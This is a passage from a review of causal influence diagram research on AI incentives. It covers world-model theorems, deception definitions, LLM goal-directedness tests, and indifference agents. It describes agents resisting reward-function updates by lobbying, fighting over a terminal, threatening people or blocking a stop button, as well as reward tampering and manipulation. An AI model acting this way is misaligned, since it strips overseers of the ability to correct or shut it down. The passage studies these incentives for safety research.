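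But their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images. This excludes most of the cases the program was built to analyse. In such a task, for example, an agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on any part of the environment. The theorem would apply to a forecaster whose forecasts don't affect the environment, but not to a recommender or to an agent that tampers with its reward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

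The theorem also requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it never observes. The paper suggests that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still have learned some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions change the environment. The agent has to achieve many goals in one environment instead of one goal in many. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

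They prove that the agent's policy is enough to estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with up to 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 for goals with up to 201. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

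This proof also relies on choices between two options. Suppose a robot will press a stiff button 100 times and can meet its goal by succeeding either at most k times or more than k times, but must commit to one of these at the start. If the button works 70% of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which it switches shows how reliable the button is.

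The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error for the agent with 51 sub-goals could be 0.02, twice the probability. That agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn low-probability transitions, but do not discuss what this means for safety, where people may most want to predict rare accidents.

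The theorem also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. Several of the program's remedies for reward tampering deliberately make agents myopic, so the theorem may not help people inspect those agents.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to pursue goals of greater length n. The result is encouraging, but realistic environments have far more states, and nobody has a complete list of them.

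*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents. Their goals can still be long sequences, but each goal needs to combine only two different sub-goals.

### What the theorems leave unknown

The model that Richens and colleagues extract is less informative than a causal influence diagram. It predicts what each action will do, but generally cannot show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. In the earlier example of the agitated users, a designer needed to know whether agitation caused clicks or merely accompanied them. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

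They also compare their result with two older kinds of inference:

| Kind of inference | What one must already have | What one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
| Extracting a world model | Policy and goal | World model |

Each method needs two of the policy, goal and world model to find the third. If a trained system's goal is uncertain, people may have only its policy, which is not enough for these methods to find the other two. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it is given, and the 2024 theorem by assuming that the experimenter knows the utility function. Both assumptions fail for a system that secretly pursues a different goal, which is the kind of system safety researchers most want to understand.

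Carey has two reservations about relying on what agents have learned: real systems are not fully general, and their designers may be unable to interpret it. The 2025 experiment eases the first concern slightly, since the method worked on agents that failed at some goals. The second is harder to answer. Richens and colleagues can extract transition probabilities without looking inside a network, which is useful when the weights are private, but they have to start with states that people understand and goals defined in terms of those states. They also caution that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

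### Deception and intention in language models

Meanwhile, members of the group began testing language models. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally defined intention and deception in causal models, gave graphical criteria for them, and illustrated the definitions with experiments on reinforcement learners and language models. In 2024, Ward, Everitt and others linked intention to a behavioural description that researchers can apply to language models.

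These definitions are useful because they concern why a system acts, so they can separate false statements made by mistake from those made to mislead. But evidence that a model intended to mislead someone does not show that its training objective gave it an incentive to, because a trained model may not follow the best policy for that objective. For the same reason, a model that behaves honestly in a test may have missed a chance to gain by deceiving.

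Comparing safety frameworks requires testing more than one finished model. To find out whether debate produces less deception than reward modeling, for example, researchers would have to train similar models under each and give them the same test. The MONA experiments came closer because they compared two training methods on the same tasks and rewards. The tests of goal-directedness that followed the work on intention used models that companies had already trained, so they cannot separate the effect of the training framework from other differences between those models.

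### Measuring goal-directedness

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully apply itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its capabilities − random score)

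Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Choosing blocks at random would give a height of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used its abilities fully. If its towers average 17.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.4 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.8. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks in a simulated world of blocks:

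| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with a noisy instrument, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
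| Combined | Plan and execute, but measure the blocks first |

The evaluation estimated what each model could do by giving it the parts of a task separately, such as estimating the height of a block. It then used 10,000 simulations to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

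Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that required measuring, they were so close to full goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues could not be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

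Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but they did no better than the other models on the task that combined planning and building. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell.

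Everitt and colleagues then changed the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but did not bring it close to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. They also found that the longer transcripts of the larger tasks could not explain the decline in measuring.

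These results show that an incentive that follows correctly from a diagram may still be a poor prediction of what a particular model will do. Another measurement has value of information, because it would help the model choose taller blocks. The diagrams assume that an agent acts on such opportunities, but these models often did not, even when the task was simple and the instructions mentioned that they could measure repeatedly.

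Everitt and colleagues raise another explanation, which is that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might then be fully pursuing that objective rather than pursuing the stated goal with limited effort. In that case the assumption of optimal behaviour could be right and the utility node wrong. The test measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

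The method also assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a small task than on a large one. If it falls short of its ability on both, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. All the tasks involve stacking blocks, though Everitt and colleagues would ideally use hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because those models often made up the environment's replies, so the scores describe ordinary chat models available in early 2025.

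*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with measurements inside the model. The researchers first tested a language model agent's capabilities, then altered its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that left the difficulty the same did not disrupt the agent's pursuit of its goal, nor did having to achieve instrumental goals along the way. But the agent was sensitive to harder tasks and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

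The researchers also trained probes, which are simple models that predict particular information from a network's activations. They tested whether the agent's activations contained information relevant to its goal before and after it reasoned about what to do. This could help explain failures that look the same from the outside but need different remedies. An agent may have lost track of the goal, or it may represent the goal but be unable to reach it. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and researchers would have to alter the activations to find out whether the agent acts on it.

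## Who used the comparisons and what limited their use

The program's members ran most of the experiments on trained systems, while outside use was mainly theoretical. In their 2021 overview, Everitt and colleagues were encouraged that other research groups had adopted causal influence diagrams. One group analysed whether an agent would try to break out of its box, another explained how an agent can learn a reward function it can't influence, and a third designed agents that are indifferent to human intervention.

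A diagram may help people understand a proposal, change their minds about whether it is safe, or lead them to a new one. Developers might also use a diagram to build or test a system that people rely on. The three projects show that the diagrams helped people understand proposals, and one project produced a new approach to design. There is much less evidence that the diagrams changed people's minds about safety or that developers used them to build or test such systems.

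Some of these researchers were close to the program. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the work on boxed agents, had drawn causal graphs with Everitt in 2018. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the work on reward learning, also co-wrote the 2019 comparison with three others. Koen Holtman, who worked alone in Eindhoven on indifference, is the clearest example of an outside user, though he thanks Everitt for many discussions.

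### Explaining proposals

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. They drew two causal graphs. In one, the agent's policy affects what it does and sees, and this history determines the reward function. In the other, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history is only evidence about those facts. They call the second kind of learning uninfluenceable. Two of the remedies in the reward tampering paper, one using a hidden reward function and the other a counterfactual reward function, meet their definition.

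Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent suggests. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The effect of asking depends on what the parents are like:

| The parents | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with each other, and are equally likely to say either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
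| Answer independently, and are equally likely to say either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Influenceable but unriggable |
| Disagree: the mother says banker and the father says doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

Learning is riggable if the agent can steer the expected result. In the last row, the child can do this by asking the mother. In the middle row, the child's choice may still determine the answer, but the child can't predict which parent will say what.

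Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn a reward for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward for losing. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

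The two graphs show clearly what uninfluenceable learning is. They are less useful for checking whether a particular process is uninfluenceable, because the child follows the same procedure in all three rows of the table. You need the probabilities of the parents' answers to tell the rows apart. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define riggability with an equation.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that should eventually have no incentive to gain power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, which is already fixed by the time its actions can affect anything outside.

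So no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to its reward. But the agent plans with its own model of the world, which might contain such a path. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about its reward. In the first, the reward is the number the operator typed. In the second, it is whatever number the record shows a week later, after people outside have had time to alter it. If nobody has ever altered a record, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the second might try to persuade the operator to alter the record after leaving.

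*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* deals with this kind of problem by specifying which hypotheses the agent considers and how probable it initially finds them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, says that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram do not by themselves show that the agent will behave nicely. The first CID paper had already noted that incentives often depend on an agent's beliefs. Because of this, the researchers had to add a substantial part to their design that the diagram of the real situation could not supply.

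The diagrams also appear in research on manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues call the diagrams a common toolkit for analysing incentives. They characterise manipulation by a system's incentives, its intent, how covert its influence is and how much harm it does, but caution that a system may have an incentive without acting on it.

Carroll and colleagues add that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward usually depends on what people do. If this is right, accurate diagrams of most systems that deal with people will contain a path through those people's opinions or behaviour, so finding one would do little to help a designer decide which system is most likely to manipulate its users.

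### Holtman's safe agent and its unsafe twin

In the second half of 2019, Holtman began trying to draw indifference methods, which the 2019 comparison had left out.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent with an input terminal. Whenever people find a flaw in the agent's reward function, they can upload a better one through it. The risk is that the agent will manipulate them to keep the old function.

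To illustrate this, Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, each petrol car is worth 2 and each electric car is worth 1. After the agent's sixth action, people normally upload a new function that values petrol cars at −2 and electric cars at 1. At each step the agent can do one of three things:

- build ten petrol cars
- build ten electric cars
- build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to postpone the update

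An agent that lobbies gives up one petrol car, worth 2, but each step of delay lets it earn 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. An ordinary agent therefore lobbies if its lobbying is effective enough, and a very persuasive one prevents the update altogether.

Holtman's safe agent has a balancing term in its reward. When the function changes from p to i, the agent receives

i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i

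where i(x, x′) is the usual reward under the new function. V_p is the total the agent could have expected if the old function had stayed in force, and V_i is the total it can expect under the new one.

For example, if the update comes with ten steps left and there is no discounting, the agent would have earned 200 under the old function and will earn 100 under the new one, so it receives an extra 100 in compensation. If it delays the update by one step, it earns 20 from petrol cars, then 90 from electric cars and 90 in compensation, which again adds up to 200. Since the delay gains it nothing, lobbying would waste a car. In the simulations of this factory, the safe agent never lobbied.

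Holtman then drew the agent as a causal influence diagram. A simplified version for one step looks like this:

```
[action] ----> (terminal signal) ------> <reward>
    |                                       ^
    '--------> (rest of the world) ---------'
```

He reports that the diagram "also perfectly models" the ordinary agent. The balancing term is part of the function that computes the reward, so adding it changes no arrows. For both agents, a path runs from the action through the terminal to the reward, so the graphical criterion permits an instrumental control incentive on the terminal. The ordinary agent has that incentive, while in the safe agent the balancing term cancels the gain from influencing the terminal.

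This is consistent with the theorems, but it shows a serious weakness in using such diagrams to compare proposals. Two agents that differed in exactly the respect Holtman cared about had the same diagram, because they differed only in the contents of the boxes. One reader had warned in the 2019 forum discussion that these contents often matter more than the connections between the boxes.

The balancing term also has a flaw that does not appear in the diagram or the first simulation. To calculate V_p, the agent imagines a future where it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. In a second simulated world, people respond to this by attacking the factory and disabling the petrol equipment. The imagined attack lowers V_p, so the agent receives less compensation and has a reason to postpone the update. It lobbied when its influence was moderate, but not when it was very weak or very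 strong.

### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman found the drawing problem much harder than he had expected. He developed and abandoned several notations before settling on the one in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, from January 2021. He gave up the balancing term and began drawing each agent with two diagrams.

One diagram represents the learning world, where the agent acts and collects observations. This can be the real world. The other represents the planning world, a model inside the agent's computer that it uses to choose its actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

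1. It uses its past observations to learn how its environment responds to actions.
2. It builds a planning world that starts from the present state of the environment.
3. It finds the policy that would earn the most reward in the planning world.
4. It takes the action that this policy recommends, but in the learning world.

An ordinary agent's planning world is as accurate as the agent can make it. In counterfactual planning, the designer deliberately makes it inaccurate in some respect. For the agent with an input terminal, the two planning worlds differ roughly as follows:

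```
Accurate planning world

[action] ----> (later terminal signal) ----> <later reward>
    |                                              ^
    '--------> (rest of the world) ----------------'

Counterfactual planning world

(present terminal signal) -----------------> <later reward>

^
[action] ----> (rest of the world) ----------------'
    |
    '--------> (later terminal signal)
```

Suppose people have told the agent to make paperclips. It can make 10 paperclips now, or it can use the terminal to upload a function that gives an enormous reward at every later step. If the agent plans using the accurate planning world, it uploads the function. It would even start a fight over the terminal with a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large. In the counterfactual planning world, uploading the function has no effect on later rewards, so an agent that plans using that world makes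 paperclips.

The safe and unsafe agents now have different diagrams. Holtman turns the path criterion from *Agent Incentives* into a design procedure. The designer draws a diagram of the planning world, finds every path to reward through the variable that the agent should ignore, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. Holtman uses diagrams to specify agents, whereas the program's members had mainly used them for analysis.

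The path is missing only from the planning world diagram. In the learning world, the agent's actions can still affect the terminal, which still determines what the agent will pursue later. Holtman remarks that a second diagram would have been unnecessary if the learning world diagram could show indifference. The planning world also addresses the problem with the boxed agent, since it represents what the agent takes to be true.

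He applied the same method to other safety mechanisms. For an emergency stop button, he leaves the button's effect out of the planning world, so the agent plans as if pressing it would do nothing. For a question-answering system, he uses a planning world where people always see a blank screen. This resembles Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, but operators don't have to hide real answers. But the system must predict how people would act after seeing a blank screen, and its records may contain no such case.

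Holtman's proposal was a new way to specify a known behaviour. He says that his agent with the counterfactual planning world behaves exactly like his earlier agent with the balancing term. Both act as if the present reward function will stay in force forever, as do the TI-ignoring agents in the 2019 reward tampering paper. The new method let a drawing show a property that had required dense proofs, and it showed how designers could combine several mechanisms in one agent.

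The behaviour has drawbacks. In one of the 2020 simulations, the safe agent stopped production just before the update to build extra petrol equipment, which it never used. In another, it skipped necessary maintenance on its electric equipment, which later broke down. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness", and compares the agent to civil servants who keep paying out a subsidy until the day the policy changes, although they know it is failing.

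Holtman also warns that removing a direct incentive may leave indirect ones. An agent might threaten people to make more paperclips, and block access to the stop button first so that its threats work better. It might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, because the design in the diagram makes it indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to the metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap.

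Holtman's work is good evidence that the 2019 comparison could lead to a new proposal, since he traces his search for a notation to that paper. It is weaker evidence that diagrams change people's judgments about safety, because he had already proved his 2020 agent's main properties without a diagram that distinguished it from the unsafe one. Cohen and colleagues could explain in a few sentences why their agent would ignore the outside world, and Armstrong and colleagues needed algebra to find the worst problems with reward learning. No diagram clearly reversed an earlier judgment in any of these projects.

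### A shared language and the modeller's freedom

Everitt and colleagues wanted to develop a shared language, not only settle individual cases. In the 2021 overview, they argue that such a language allows researchers to develop concepts that apply to many systems.

The comments below the overview contain a small example of its use. A reader who worked on causal models pointed the group to two papers on policies that act along only some causal paths. A group member replied that the second paper looked relevant to their work in a rather different context, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language".

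A common notation also gives critics something specific to discuss. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Gorman started from the group's own diagram of a content recommender to raise their objection about influence without an incentive to control.

A later forum review of the 2019 comparison was less favourable. The reviewer greatly admired its short explanations of the frameworks, and found its account of iterated distillation and amplification clearer than anything the proposal's originator had written. The diagram of reward modeling also made that framework easier to understand. But the reviewer did not think the diagrams were very useful overall, and doubted that safety problems would simply emerge from formal models, because the person drawing the diagram has so much freedom.

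Holtman could draw two accurate diagrams of his safe agent, one that hid its safety and one that made it obvious. Someone who wanted to promote a proposal could choose the more flattering diagram. The causal incentives group can reply that a diagram at least makes the choice public, because a critic can point to a missing arrow or to two variables that the modeller has merged. This is an advantage over an argument in words, where such assumptions are easy to overlook.

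Two people who accept the same diagram of a proposal will rule out the same incentives when they apply the graphical criteria, but two competent people may draw different diagrams of it. So the notation is better suited to explaining a framework, or locating a disagreement about it, than to deciding which of two frameworks is safer.

### Practical tests and audits

At the end of his June 2024 thesis, Carey judged that his research had succeeded in making safety problems clearer and better organised. His main example was that path-specific objectives had unified several earlier proposals. He also cited later theoretical papers that had built on the models, including work by Jørgensen and colleagues on unfairness and by Ward and colleagues on deception.

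He claimed only "a partial success at this stage" in informing the design of safe AI. He named two cases where researchers had put the ideas into practice: the simulated recommender with path-specific objectives, and work by Ward and colleagues that applied a behavioural counterpart of instrumental control incentives to language models.

Carey's other examples were proposals. He said that both Carroll and colleagues and Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggested using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation. Sharkey and colleagues (2024) suggested using incentive concepts in safety audits. Such an audit would be valuable if it could warn developers about a training procedure before they had trained a harmful model, but the auditor would need an accurate diagram of the procedure.

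Carey gives no example of a product that developers redesigned because of a diagram. The tests on language models came closest to systems in general use, but they measured how finished models behave. Later, in 2025, *MONA* trained language models with a method whose diagram lacks the harmful path, though only on research tasks. Carey wrote that few researchers had tried to turn the theory into practical specifications, and that it was too early to tell how well their efforts would work.

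### Carey's explanation

Carey suggests that there are few practical studies partly because people rarely have the causal knowledge they need. For example, if a recommender has learned to manipulate its users, developers who want to retrain it with a path-specific objective need to know either how the system models the manipulation or how users' preferences would have developed without it. But most advanced AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users may be expensive to collect.

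Carey doubts that designers can yet rely on extracting this knowledge from capable agents. He recommends testing whether advanced agents contain causal models, as other researchers have done with networks that play chess and Othello. He adds that even with the right model, the safer system might perform worse than the original, giving developers a reason not to adopt it.

The graphical criteria are also limited because they show whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is. A recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing a user's opinions has the same diagram as one that could double its clicks. A developer with limited time would want to fix the second system first, but couldn't tell from the diagrams which system that was.

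Carey adds that his work on shutdown showed how much can depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. For example, a chatbot that obeys its user and one that does the opposite of what its user asks both respond to the request.

To measure an incentive's strength, researchers would need to calculate the quantities in its definition, which depend on counterfactuals. Response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives are all defined by comparing or combining what happens under different decisions or conditions. For example, measuring how much a recommender gains from agitating a user may require knowing how that user would have reacted to an inflammatory post while in the mood that a calm post would have produced. Researchers can't observe this because they can't show the user only the calm post and only the inflammatory post on the same occasion.

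Experiments on many users can settle some of these questions with further assumptions, but no data can answer others, as with the two gardens in the sprinkler example. Extracting a model from a capable agent might not help, because Richens and Everitt's theorem covers the effects of interventions and not these counterfactuals. Carey concludes that researchers will have to assume that certain variables are independent or find definitions that are easier to test.

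These explanations fit the record, but Carey offers them as possible reasons and did not survey researchers who chose other methods. They also leave out the difficulty that a system may not act on an opportunity that an optimal agent would take. Carroll and colleagues mention this difficulty, and the tests of goal-directedness later confirmed it for some language models. A developer worried about a particular model may learn more by testing it than by working out what an ideal agent would do in its place.

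Carey advises starting with a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could provide a first analysis by identifying which observations would change an optimal agent's decision. A full treatment would also have to measure how much each observation matters and establish whether the system is able to report its reasons. No analysis of incentives can settle whether it is able to, because a system might benefit from reporting its reasons and still be unable to do so.
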